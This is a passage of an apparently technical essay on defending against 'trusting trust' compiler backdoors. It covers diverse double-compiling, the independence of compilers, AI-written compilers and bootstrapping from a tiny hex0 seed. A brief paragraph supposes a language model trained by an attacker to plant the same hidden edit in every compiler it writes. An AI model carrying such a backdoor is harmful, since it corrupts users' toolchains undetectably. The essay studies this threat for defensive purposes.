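Wheeler uses the term "pop-up" attack for malicious source code that appears in some versions of a compiler but not others. Suppose a defender has verified version 1 with DDC, and an attacker can alter the source repository but not any executables. The attacker adds a self-copying backdoor to the source of version 2 and removes it in version 3.

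| Version | Source | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | Clean, and verified with DDC |
| 2 | Contains the backdoor | Contains the backdoor, and corresponds to its source |
| 3 | Clean | Contains the backdoor, because version 2 built it |

A reviewer who compares the source of version 1 with that of version 3 will find no trace of the attack, and the earlier DDC result doesn't apply to later executables. Thorough reviewers who read every change in between would find it. Wheeler thinks the safest remedy is to run DDC on every release before anyone uses it as a compiler. If that takes too many resources, he recommends running it at unpredictable times, which shortens the period of exposure and makes the attacker more likely to be caught.

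Whether this remedy works depends on which source the investigator uses as s_P. If version 3 is its own parent, she uses the clean source of version 3 in both steps. Stage2 then has no backdoor, and the mismatch exposes the attack. But if the developers directly released the file that version 2 produced, s_P is the source of version 2. The trusted compiler accurately translates the backdoor in that source, stage1 inserts it into stage2, and the two corrupted files match. Assumption 2 is false, so the match proves nothing. Checking version 2 with DDC would not have helped, because its executable corresponds to its malicious source. The investigator therefore has to read the parent's source as carefully as the compiler's own.

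### Whether trust only moves elsewhere

Gadi Evron's *Trusting Trust* (2009) drew lessons for network security from Thompson's lecture. Shortly afterward, Wheeler announced his dissertation on a mailing list. Evron liked the work but replied that the problem goes beyond compilers, because one can keep following the chain of trust up and down until one takes something on "blind faith". Wheeler answered that c_A can include the whole operating system if its source is available. He agreed that people must eventually accept some components as trustworthy enough, but denied that this is blind faith once a separate system has checked them. Evron replied that this was exactly the point, since the user now trusts the second system to have no backdoor.

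Evron is right, and Wheeler concedes, that DDC doesn't end the regress. But the user no longer needs to trust any one compiler completely. She only needs to trust that the two are not corrupted in the same way, and if she doubts that, she can repeat the test with a third. How much she gains depends on how independent the compilers are. Jeremiah Orians, who favours building compilers up from a small trusted base, objected in 2023 that DDC contributes nothing unless someone proves either that one compiler is trustworthy or that two share no compromise. He has the condition right, but it doesn't need to be proved, because evidence that a shared compromise is unlikely also makes a match informative.

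Wheeler uses "trusted" in a narrower sense than the ordinary one, which other critics miss when they ask why anyone who has a trusted compiler doesn't use it for everything. A user may have good grounds for believing that an obscure old compiler contains nothing aimed at the source of GCC, but much weaker grounds for believing that it is safe for every program she compiles. Using it for everything would also make her depend on a single compiler again.

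This reply also answers much of what Štikonas said. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, agrees that building up from a tiny executable counters the attack, but only for people willing to use only the resulting compiler, a limit DDC does not have. Wheeler considers a compiler built this way an excellent c_T.

### The dispute over "fully"

In the title of his dissertation, Wheeler claims to "fully" counter the attack. A critic who writes as "paulj" announced a written critique of DDC in September 2010, in LWN's *Comments on "Security in the 20-teens"* (2010), and argued with Wheeler on the same Linux news site in 2013. The critic thought DDC very useful but maintained that, as Thompson had concluded, people must still either build the whole system themselves or trust whoever supplied the rest. The critic also asked why anyone would still have to decide how much verification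 was enough if DDC had fully countered the attack.

Wheeler (2013), in *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"*, replied that there is a third way, in which several parties check one another, as independent auditors check a company's books. He reads Thompson's problem as having to trust an executable with no practical way to verify it independently. DDC provides a way, so he argues that it fully solves the problem. On his page, he also gives a more modest reason for using "fully" in his dissertation's title. He needed to distinguish the dissertation from his 2005 paper, which covered fewer compilers.

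The critic is right about the phrase "fully countering", which most readers would take to mean that the attack can no longer succeed unnoticed. Wheeler's own conclusion is more cautious. He writes that passing the test is not a mathematical proof but "more like a legal one", unless someone has proved c_T and its environment sound.

Wheeler has a better case than Thompson, who told his audience that they couldn't trust code they had not totally created themselves. With DDC, a programmer can write one slow compiler that handles a single program, use it to check a compiler written by strangers, and then use the strangers' compiler for everything else. She no longer has to write all her tools herself, though she still depends on the hardware and on any software outside the test.

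The critic also suggested that attackers could disguise their work as ordinary bugs like those Wheeler found in tcc. Wheeler called this "exactly backwards", because DDC is sensitive enough to expose ordinary bugs as well as attacks. He is right about DDC's sensitivity, but the disguise could still fool an investigator who blames a known bug for a mismatch and doesn't repeat the test.

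## Choosing an independent second compiler

A match is stronger evidence when the two compilers are less likely to contain the same hidden code. An investigator can run DDC on the trusted compiler c_T too, but that takes a third compiler, and eventually she needs some other reason for confidence. Wheeler thinks a complete formal proof is usually too difficult for industrial compilers. As an easier alternative, he proposes diversity, which means choosing a compiler so different from the one under test that an attacker is unlikely to have corrupted both in the same way.

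### What makes two compilers independent

The two compilers should come from different authors and organisations, because an attacker then has to break into two build processes. They should share no source code and preferably no ancestor, since a backdoor in a shared ancestor could have reached both.

Compilers can also be related through their executables. If the developers of c_T built their first version with an early GCC, a corrupted GCC could have inserted code that activates when c_T compiles GCC's source. Wheeler considers this difficult because developers do this early, often before an attacker has heard of the new compiler. One likely hiding place is the code that reads and writes files, but programmers trying to make a compiler faster tend to examine that code at the machine level.

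The second compiler's age also matters, because a compiler from 1995 is very unlikely to contain a trigger for a program written in 2015. Someone could deliberately write the newer program to set off an old trigger, but they would have to know that the trigger exists. Using a new compiler to check an old one gives less assurance, because the new compiler's makers could have studied the old one. The investigator also has to establish that her old copy is authentic. Wheeler recommends using original media, comparing the copy with those other people have kept, and using more than one hash function in case someone breaks one.

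Running the second compiler on a different processor and operating system protects against hidden code outside the compiler, and against code that works on only one kind of machine. An emulator gives some of this protection, especially one written for the test. The machine should run nothing else and have little or no network access.

Rebuilding GNU Mes with three versions of GCC produced identical results. Wheeler says this increased confidence only to a limited extent, because all three builds used GCC and ran on Linux distributions that shared many components, including the C library and the kernel.

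The investigator can also alter the source before c_T compiles it. She might rename variables, reorder statements whose order doesn't matter, or translate the program into another language. The altered source still describes the same compiler, so stage1 should behave the same way, and she then uses stage1 to compile the original s_A. A trigger that looks for particular lines of the parent's source will probably miss the altered version. More drastically, she can add an unrelated function to the program and discard its output afterwards. In either case, the tool that makes the changes becomes part of c_T and needs the same trust.

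### What each kind of compiler offers

| Choice of c_T | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| An old compiler | It predates the program it has to compile | It may reject modern source and need old hardware or an emulator |
| A rival vendor's compiler | Separate staff and build machines, and it is ready to use | Licence fees, and often no access to its source |
| A small compiler written for the purpose | People can read all of it, and it can be slow | Weeks or months of skilled work |
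| A secret compiler | Attackers can't prepare for it | Outsiders can't repeat the test until its owner publishes it |
| A formally verified compiler | A proof rules out whole classes of mistranslation | It accepts few languages, and the proof may not cover the executable |
| An older version of the compiler under test | It is likely to accept the source | It may have inherited the same backdoor |

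A rival's compiler needs more scrutiny now than it did in 2009. Wheeler used Intel's icc to check GCC, but Intel has since replaced icc with a compiler based on LLVM, the open-source project behind the Clang compiler. Intel's current compiler is therefore closely related to Clang, which matters to anyone using it to test Clang.

A verified compiler can still contain a backdoor if the proof covers only its source code. Xavier Leroy used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the assembly output of his C compiler, CompCert, behaves as the C source specifies. The proof covers CompCert's own source, which Coq converts into an OCaml program. An ordinary OCaml compiler then produces the executable, so a backdoor in that compiler could add code that the proof doesn't cover. CompCert also usually relies on GCC's tools for preprocessing, assembling and linking, which someone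 testing GCC would have to replace. And because CompCert compiles only C, it can't compile GCC 4.8 or later, whose source is in C++.

CakeML closes the first of these gaps. It compiles a language based on Standard ML, and its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant. This gave them a theorem about the compiler's machine code as well as its source. But CakeML can't compile C either. To test a C compiler with it, the investigator would have to write another C compiler in CakeML's language. She could trust CakeML to translate that program correctly, but she would have no proof that the program itself was correct.

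### The attacker's options

Wheeler also considers how an attacker who knows about DDC might defeat it. An attacker who controls the test could let both compilations finish and then replace stage2 with a copy of c_A, which is another reason to isolate the test machine. If the investigator isolates the machine and obtains c_A without relying on the suspect system, the attacker would have to corrupt c_T to match.

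Wheeler argues that DDC gives the defender the advantage, which is unusual in computer security. Normally a defender has to protect every component because an attacker needs only one weak point. To evade DDC, an attacker has to corrupt in advance every compiler the defender might choose. The defender can choose after the attack, use several compilers, or write a new one and keep it secret until the test.

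The number of triggers an attacker needs grows with the square of the number of compilers, because any compiler might be used to check any other. Each corrupted compiler needs one trigger for its own source, so that the corruption survives recompilation, and one for the source of every other compiler. Ten compilers would need 100 triggers, all aimed at source code that maintainers keep changing.

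Wheeler also points out that the two corruptions must have exactly the same effect on the result. That is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Thompson's backdoor edits the source text and leaves the translation to the rest of the compiler, and an attacker can put the same edit into c_T. Take a compiler that is its own parent, and write s for its clean source and s* for the source with the hidden tests added:

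```
stage1 = c(s, c_T)       behaves as s* specifies, because c_T edits s into s*
stage2 = c(s, stage1)    equals c_A, because stage1 makes the same edit
```

The hard parts of this attack are getting malicious code into the second compiler, c_T, and predicting that the defender will use it. The attacker doesn't have to make any machine code match by hand. Altering the source is a good defence, because the attacker's edit depends on recognising particular lines.

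The defender loses the advantage when attackers can predict the second compiler. If a language has only one usable compiler, the only candidate may be an older version of the compiler under test. A popular language can have the same problem when a compiler's source uses extensions that few other compilers accept, as Wheeler found when icc rejected several versions of GCC. A project that tests every release with the same announced compiler also shows attackers which compiler to target.

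If no suitable second compiler exists, Wheeler suggests creating one. Someone can extend an existing compiler, convert the source of the compiler under test into a form that another compiler accepts, or write a new implementation, as Courant and colleagues did for OCaml. Patents can deter people from writing a second implementation, as can copyright claims over programming interfaces.

### Independent programmers who make the same mistakes

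Programs written by different people can still contain the same errors. In N-version programming, several teams each write a version of the same program, and the system uses the majority's answer. The expected benefit assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of this assumption.

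Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

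The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Shared failures occurred across the two universities as well as within them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are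 harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Advocates of N-version programming criticized it, and the two researchers defended their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that N-version programming may still help but can be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict.

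### Does the result undermine DDC?

A member of Wheeler's doctoral committee asked how DDC differs from N-version programming. Wheeler replied that Knight and Leveson studied programmers who were trying to meet the same specification and made mistakes, whereas DDC looks for a compiler that someone has built to do something different. Two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident. He added that DDC has only one relevant input, the sources s_P and s_A, while Knight and Leveson's experiment had a million.

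He is right about accidents. Two people may both overlook a case in geometry, but they won't both accidentally write code that recognises a login program. Knight and Leveson also counted programs as failing together even if their wrong answers differed, while DDC misses a corruption only if the two executables are identical. Even the cosine mistake, which four programs contained, made more than one of them fail on the same input for only eight of the million inputs.

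Wheeler concedes that the experiment does apply when both compilers mistranslate the source in the same way by accident. He expects this to be rare in mature compilers, since they pass large test suites and regularly compile themselves. But tcc compiled itself for some time with the sign-extension fault. Wheeler found the fault because his c_T was GCC, which didn't have it. If c_T had been another version of tcc with the same fault, the two executables would probably have matched on that point and he would have missed it.

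His argument about deliberate corruption is weaker. He writes that a matching attack in a trusted compiler is extremely unlikely "by definition", which assumes the independence that the investigator needs to establish. A random bug is unlikely to affect the one input that matters, but an attacker knows which source the investigator will compile and can target it.

DDC therefore survives the objection, but Knight and Leveson's practical advice still applies to it. They point out that hardware designers look for causes that could make redundant parts fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail separately.

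### Why a common cause matters more than another checker

A simple calculation shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose that an investigator uses three compilers as checkers, and that each has a 10% chance of containing corruption that matches the compiler under test. The figure is unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic easy. If the three risks are independent, the chance that all three checkers fail is

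```
0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%
```

Now suppose that half of each checker's risk comes from one cause that affects all three at once, such as a corrupted library that they all use. That cause has a probability of 0.05. When it is absent, each checker still has its own separate risk, q, which has to bring its total back to 10%:

```
0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10,         so q ≈ 0.053
all three fail:  0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050, or 5%
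```

The true risk is about fifty times the estimate that assumes independence. Adding more checkers barely reduces it:

| Number of checkers | All fail, no shared risk | All fail, a tenth of the risk shared | All fail, half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | practically 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

When checkers share half of their risk, going from three checkers to ten adds almost no safety. Cutting the shared part from half to a tenth makes three checkers nearly five times as safe. An investigator with two similar compilers should therefore replace a library they share before she looks for a third compiler of the same kind.

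But she can't measure the shared part. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom. The likelihood of compiler attacks is even harder to estimate, because so few have been discovered. She can use the calculation to decide what to fix, but not to state how safe a particular match is.

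### Compilers written by AI

Cost used to be the main obstacle to having several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that N independent versions cost about N times as much as one, but that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again.

This approach can now produce compilers. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. At the time, it couldn't compile every project, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those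 GCC compiled with all optimisations off. It also relied on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 machines. Newer models should produce better compilers for less money.

The new compiler's slow output wouldn't matter in DDC, but its connections to GCC need checking if GCC is the compiler under test. When the agents got stuck on Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and the agents could narrow it down. This method could lead the new compiler to copy GCC's mistakes. The agents mainly learned whether the system worked, so the method is not an obvious way for a backdoor to get from GCC into the new compiler.

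The assembler and linker are a more direct risk. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration because the new compiler's own versions were still buggy. If GCC's assembler or linker contained hidden code, it could add that code to anything the new compiler produced. An investigator would need a different assembler and linker, and would also have to consider the Rust compiler that built the new compiler. The model had very probably learned from GCC's published source during training, but it couldn't have learned a trusting-trust backdoor there, because such a backdoor isn't in the source.

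The new compiler may also be unable to compile GCC. Carlini doesn't list GCC among the programs it compiles, and recent versions of GCC are written in C++. The investigator could try using the new compiler to build an old version of GCC written in C, then use that version to build a newer one. The new compiler and the old GCC would then both be part of c_T, and she would have to review the old version's source too.

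With those precautions, a compiler like this could be a good check on an older one, because it didn't exist when an attacker would have had to corrupt it. Its price also makes Wheeler's secret compiler practical for many organisations. They could order a new compiler for a single test, keep it private until the test is over, and then publish it so that others can repeat the work. Someone still has to review its source. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, judged Claude's compiler a competent textbook implementation, and a conventional design is easier to review. A smaller compiler, written to compile just one program, would be easier still.

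Two AI-written compilers may be much less independent than they look. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs from five agent systems, using many models and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. When two programs from different agent systems both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs. The main cause was that many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

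Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three that voted, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419.

Shared failures are a bigger problem when the programs come from the same model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from one model achieved only 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Groups drawn from more than one model achieved 44%. Changing the programming language helped a little, but asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Most of the models were small or already dated. The stronger models' failures differed more from those of other models, but programs from the same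 model still tended to fail together.

These experiments measured accidental errors, but DDC has to deal with planted ones, for which a shared model could be a more serious common cause. If an attacker had trained a model to add a particular hidden edit to any compiler it wrote, two compilers from that model could both contain the edit and, by the argument about s*, reproduce a matching backdoor. An investigator who wants two AI-written checkers should therefore get them from different developers' models, build them with different tools, and have someone other than those models review the source.

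## Rebuilding the tools from a small readable program

An investigator can also stop using the inherited compiler. She starts with an executable small enough to read in full, uses it to build a slightly more capable tool from source, and then uses each new tool to build the next until she has a modern compiler. Programmers call this process bootstrapping and the first executable the bootstrap seed.

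Linux distributions traditionally start from a much bigger seed, made up of ready-made copies of a compiler, a C library, a shell and other basic tools. In the GNU Guix distribution, whose developers have done much of the work on bootstrapping, these files once totaled about 250 MB. The project's *Guix Reduces Bootstrap Seed by 50%* calls them "practically non-auditable". The smallest seed in use today is 181 bytes.

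### A seed that people can check by hand

The seed is a program called hex0, from Jeremiah Orians's stage0 project. It reads a text file of two-digit numbers in base sixteen and writes the byte that each number stands for, ignoring comments. Here are three lines of hex0 code from Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues (2021), in *parts.rst*, with simpler comments:

```
39D3       ; compare two numbers
74 14      ; if they are equal, skip the next 20 bytes
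83EB 02    ; otherwise subtract 2
```

Given these lines, hex0 writes the seven bytes `39 D3 74 14 83 EB 02`. Its source is the same kind of file, so hex0 can build itself. That would prove little for an ordinary compiler, since a backdoored one also reproduces itself, but anyone can convert hex0's digits without hex0, even on paper. The GNU Guix manual argues that the seed can count as source code because the digits and the bytes are equivalent.

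Orians doesn't want people to trust the ready-made seeds. The collection carries the warning "NEVER TRUST ANYTHING IN HERE", and when a user asked about it in 2021, Orians replied that he could be an evil genius who had tampered with the files undetectably. He suggested generating the seed from its source by any method the user liked. In *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, Faase gives a one-line command that does this with two common Unix tools. Faase also wrote a converter in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward programming language with only eight commands. Its output was identical to the official seed.

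These conversions show that the bytes match the digits, but someone still has to work out what the instructions do. The defence company Helsing did this for the 256-byte version that the package manager Nix uses, and describes the work in *Trusting trust - building Nix from a manually verified seed*. Of the 256 bytes, 84 are headers that Linux needs to load the program, and 172 are code. The code makes five system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open or read a file. Helsing's reviewers made 121 checks and found nothing wrong.

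The seed for 32-bit x86 processors has shrunk from 357 bytes to 190, and then to 181 according to Nieuwenhuizen's *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes "Trusting Trust"* (2025). A smaller seed isn't always easier to check. In GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024), developers discussing the 190-byte version noted that it saves space by relying on values that already happen to be in the right registers. A reviewer has to work out why those values are right. Orians said in the same chat that he preferred code that was easy to reason about and left the clever savings to others.

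### From hex0 to GCC

Each tool in the chain takes over some work that the programmer previously did by hand. In hex0 she has to count the length of every jump, and if she adds an instruction in between, she has to count again. The next three languages remove this chore and then let her use names for instructions:

```
hex0    74 14                       she counts the 20 bytes herself
hex1    0F84 %b                     jump to the place labelled b
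hex2    74 !loop_options_done       jump to a place with a longer name
M0      je %loop_options_done       the instruction has a name too
```

After M0 come compilers for growing parts of C. The versions below are those in live-bootstrap, a project that automates the whole chain.

| Stage | What it adds | What a reviewer has to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns digits into bytes | 181 to 357 bytes, depending on the version |
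| hex1 | One-letter labels | Commented machine code, with jumps counted by hand |
| hex2 | Long labels and more kinds of address | Commented machine code with short labels |
| M0 | Names for instructions | The program, and whether each name stands for the right bytes |
| cc_x86 | A small subset of C | A compiler in assembly language, for one type of processor |
| M2-Planet | A larger subset of C, for several types of processor | A compiler in simple C |
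| GNU Mes | A Scheme interpreter, and a C compiler that runs on it | About 5,000 lines of simple C for the interpreter, plus the compiler in Scheme |
| tcc 0.9.26, then 0.9.27 | Most of standard C | The source, and 27 patches to the first version |
| GCC 4.0.4, 4.7.4, 10.4.0 and 13.1.0 | Optimisation, then C++ | The full source of each version and of the tools that build it |

Helsing's reviewers also checked the early stages, up to the small C compiler. They compared each program with two other versions of it in assembly language, and confirmed that it made only the system calls it needed. They found a few small flaws, including a definition that gave a shift instruction a name that didn't quite fit its machine code. This mismatch was harmless, but a wrong definition could mislead anyone reading a program that used it.

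Janneke Nieuwenhuizen began GNU Mes in 2016 to connect these tiny tools to ordinary compilers. M2-Planet can build the Mes interpreter, and the C compiler that runs on Mes can build tcc, the small compiler on which Wheeler first tried DDC. The first tcc lacks some features, so live-bootstrap rebuilds it three times, adding support for large integers and fractional numbers. It later builds GCC 4.7.4 because that is the last version written in C, and it can compile the C++ source of GCC 10.4.0.

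Most of the source code that a reviewer must read is near the top of the chain. Faase (2025) warns in *Reviewing live-bootstrap* that the project depends on a lot of source code besides its tiny seed. Building GCC requires many other programs, and some of their source releases include generated files. A builder who uses such a file relies on whoever generated it. *live-bootstrap* (Štikonas, Dersey and fosslinux, 2021) therefore excludes generated configuration scripts and parsers, and any executables other than the seeds. The attack on xz shows why this matters, since its script went unnoticed in a release archive where people expected generated files.

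The rule makes the chain much longer. For example, the source of the programming language Perl contains files that only a Perl program can generate. The live-bootstrap developers start with Perl 5.000, the version 5 release with the fewest such files, and have rewritten its two remaining generator scripts in another language. They then build six later versions, each with the help of the one before. Python takes eight versions, from 2.0.1 to 3.11.1. Even so, in July 2025 a developer reported in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025) that the Perl steps still contained a few generated files, some trivial and some "quite problematic".

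An LWN reader objected in 2021 that this work adds little trust in practice, because an attacker could put code into GCC's published source that recognises the login program OpenSSH and miscompiles it, and hardly anyone would notice. This is a fair objection to any claim that a bootstrapped compiler is safe. But one careful reader can find such code and show it to everyone else, whereas a trusting-trust backdoor in an inherited compiler leaves no evidence in the source.

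### The executables that remain

In 2023 GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that more than 22,000 packages were built up from the 357-byte hex0 seed. Before this step, Guix had already cut its seed files from 250 MB to about 60 MB, by Nieuwenhuizen's figure. But the announcement also mentions a 25 MiB executable of Guile, a Scheme interpreter that Guix uses to run the first build steps. It is about 73,000 times the size of the seed, and hidden code in it could alter the files those steps produce. The developers planned to reduce its role. In October 2025 Nieuwenhuizen wrote that Guix could not yet fully claim to have fixed the trusting-trust problem, though it was excitingly close.

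Guix also runs its bootstrap on an existing Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system. In June 2026 a participant in GNU Guix's IRC channel described how a kernel could carry Thompson's attack (*IRC channel logs*, 2026). Whenever the corrupted kernel ran a compiler, it would add its malicious code to the output, and so spread to the next kernel someone compiled.

The live-bootstrap project can do without the existing kernel. The computer starts from the tiny first stage of builder-hex0, which translates the second stage, a minimal kernel, from hex0 code and runs it. This kernel builds hex0 and a very simple shell from hex0 code, then runs the early tools that build Mes and tcc. Tcc then compiles Fiwix, a simple imitation of an old version of Linux, and Fiwix runs the build until Linux can replace it. Before compiling Linux, live-bootstrap deletes the generated files that come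 with the Linux source and removes the machine code embedded in four drivers.

But a computer with an empty disk can't start the process, so another machine has to copy the seed and source files to the disk. Štikonas and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. If that machine is compromised, it could alter the files as it copies them. A builder can reduce the risk by preparing the disk on several unrelated machines and comparing the results.

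| System | Executables it starts from | What else the builder relies on |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Guix, as announced in 2023 | The hex0 seed and the 25 MiB Guile | The running Linux kernel, firmware and chips |
| live-bootstrap, without an existing kernel | The first stage of builder-hex0 | The machine that prepares the disk, firmware and chips |
| Nix, as Helsing uses it | The 256-byte hex0 seed | The first copy of Nix, the running operating system, firmware and chips |

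Helsing goes too far in writing that a self-copying backdoor has "simply nowhere" to hide in the chain. The company acknowledges that an inherited compiler built the copy of Nix that runs the bootstrap, and that a backdoor there could in principle interfere with the build. Its remedy is to rebuild Nix with the new tools and compare the result with the original copy.

Few distributions had a complete bootstrap in 2025. In the GNU Guix chat logs from that May, someone asked for a list and a Guix developer could name only live-bootstrap and Guix, though another participant said it wasn't hard to build the Gentoo distribution from live-bootstrap. Another project, StageX, also starts from 181 bytes. According to the Linux Security Summit programme (LSSNA, 2026), several independent parties must reproduce and sign each StageX build before release, so that no single person or computer can compromise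 it.

These systems depend heavily on 32-bit x86 processors. In December 2024 the developers said in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024) that live-bootstrap's 64-bit x86 version was incomplete because the step from Mes to tcc still crashed. Guix avoids this problem by building its 64-bit system from the 32-bit seed. Newer processor types are harder to support. GCC gained support for RISC-V, an open processor design, only after its source had moved to C++, so no version simple enough for the early chain could produce RISC-V code. Ekaitz Zarraga had to add that support to an older GCC.

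### How bootstrapping and DDC support each other

DDC tests the executable that people already use, while bootstrapping replaces it. A security team that builds its own compiler from hex0 and switches to it no longer depends on the old compiler, but still doesn't know whether the old one was corrupt. To find out, the team can use the new compiler as the trusted compiler in DDC.

DDC fails without a suitable second compiler, while a bootstrap fails without a readable path from the seed to the compiler. Developers of ordinary software can break that path without noticing. GCC began requiring C++ in 2013, and the GNU C library began requiring Python in 2018. Each change forced people who build from a seed to find a new route.

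DDC can check a program in the chain that nobody has yet rebuilt from source. Before 2023, Guix's seed included a prebuilt executable of Mes. Developers had already compiled Mes on Guix, Nix and Debian, using a different major version of GCC on each, and got identical files. Wheeler believes this was the first public use of DDC on an executable outside his own tests. The developers later got the same file with tcc, although Wheeler found few details of that run. The tcc result would be more valuable because tcc and GCC are separate compilers.

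Štikonas argued that a second compilation would add nothing to a bootstrapped compiler, and he was largely right about backdoors inherited from other compilers. But a kernel or a preparation machine can still corrupt a bootstrap, and a second run in a different environment can expose that. For example, if someone runs live-bootstrap once on an existing Linux system and once from builder-hex0, and both runs produce the same hashes, the Linux kernel probably didn't tamper with the first run.

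Publishing the hashes would let many people share the work. In the June 2026 chat, a participant imagined 100 people bootstrapping a kernel and getting the same result, after which anyone could accept a tool that reproduced those hashes. As with rebuilders, the number of people matters less than how much their equipment differs.

Some bootstrappers have reasons besides security. In *Bootstrapping Is Not Security Paranoia*, alganet (2026) writes that making every stage rebuild cleanly exposed hidden assumptions and made the system more predictable. The leftover library that made Wheeler's first GCC comparison fail was one such assumption.

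### Firmware and chips

Even builder-hex0 needs a working computer to run on. When the machine is switched on, firmware stored in a chip prepares the processor and memory, then loads the first program from the disk. Corrupted firmware could alter that program. On supported machines, an owner can replace the manufacturer's firmware with open-source firmware such as Libreboot. *Libreboot 26.10 “Ominous Olive” released! With full UEFI support* (Rowe, 2026) announced release 26.10 in October.

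The owner then has to make sure that the right firmware is on the chip, even though the computer that writes it there might be compromised. A reader's comment on LWN's *Bootstrappable builds* (2021) suggests having several computers take turns reading and rewriting the chip in random order, with their radios removed so that they can't communicate. No computer can predict whether another will inspect the chip after it, so any tampering will probably be detected. The method still requires a trustworthy device for connecting the chip to the computers, and a reproducible build of the firmware.

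Replacing the firmware doesn't replace the processor's microcode, the internal program that carries out some of the processor's instructions. Processor makers issue microcode updates as signed files, generally without source code, so outsiders can't rebuild the microcode or run DDC on it.

Wheeler thinks DDC could apply to chips in principle, but sees two obstacles, one of them legal. Chip designers license parts of their designs from other companies, and those companies typically forbid both the designers and the manufacturers to obtain or use the details. The designers and manufacturers may therefore have no lawful way to find out what should be on the finished chip.

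The other obstacle is comparing the chips. A short program can check whether two files are identical, bit for bit. Two chips made from the same design always differ slightly, so an inspector has to decide which differences matter. She also has to look inside, which traditionally means destroying the chip layer by layer. Even a perfect result would apply only to the chip she examined, since the next one from the same factory might be different.

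Published attacks show how small a harmful difference can be. Wheeler cites work on dopants, the impurities that give parts of a silicon chip their electrical properties. Changing them can make a transistor misbehave while the wiring above it looks normal. He also describes A2, a sabotaged processor that researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated in 2016. The attack can need as little as one added gate, a basic switching element, in a processor that has millions or more. It stays inactive until an unlikely sequence of events sets it off, so ordinary testing would be very unlikely to trigger it. A single employee at a chip factory could plant it.

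Imaging has improved since then. In 2019 researchers in Switzerland and the United States reported an X-ray technique, ptychographic laminography, that can map a chip's interior without damaging it. Wheeler thinks designers might be able to use it to check that manufactured chips match their designs. The technique would make it practical to use a chip after examining it. But a map of the wiring might not show a change in the dopants, and the inspector would need the original design to compare it with.

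A user can also make a chip harder for its manufacturer to tamper with by setting up its logic after buying it. Gabriel Somlo built a computer that runs Linux on this kind of chip, called a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). The manufacturer can't easily target a particular function because it doesn't know which part of the chip will perform it, although Wheeler warns that it could still build in a way to disable the chip. In 2020 the machine ran at about 65 MHz, which is far slower than an ordinary computer but fast enough for a compilation that has to run only once. Such a machine could serve as an independent check on faster ones.

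An investigator who can't compare two chips directly can run the same bootstrap on processors from different makers and compare the hashes of the files they produce. If one processor altered the build, the hashes would differ unless the others made exactly the same change. To make that change, circuits designed years earlier would have to detect a running compiler from its instructions alone and alter the right bytes of its output.

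This comparison doesn't protect the computers themselves. A backdoor such as A2 could give an attacker control of a machine that had produced correct hashes in every test. So most people who bootstrap their tools stop at the firmware or the chip and rely on its maker. They still depend on much less than before. A corrupted compiler can spread to any computer through an ordinary download, but an attacker usually needs access to a chip's design or manufacture to corrupt it, and can't change its circuits after it has been sold.

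## How an AI system's faults can reach the tools that audit it

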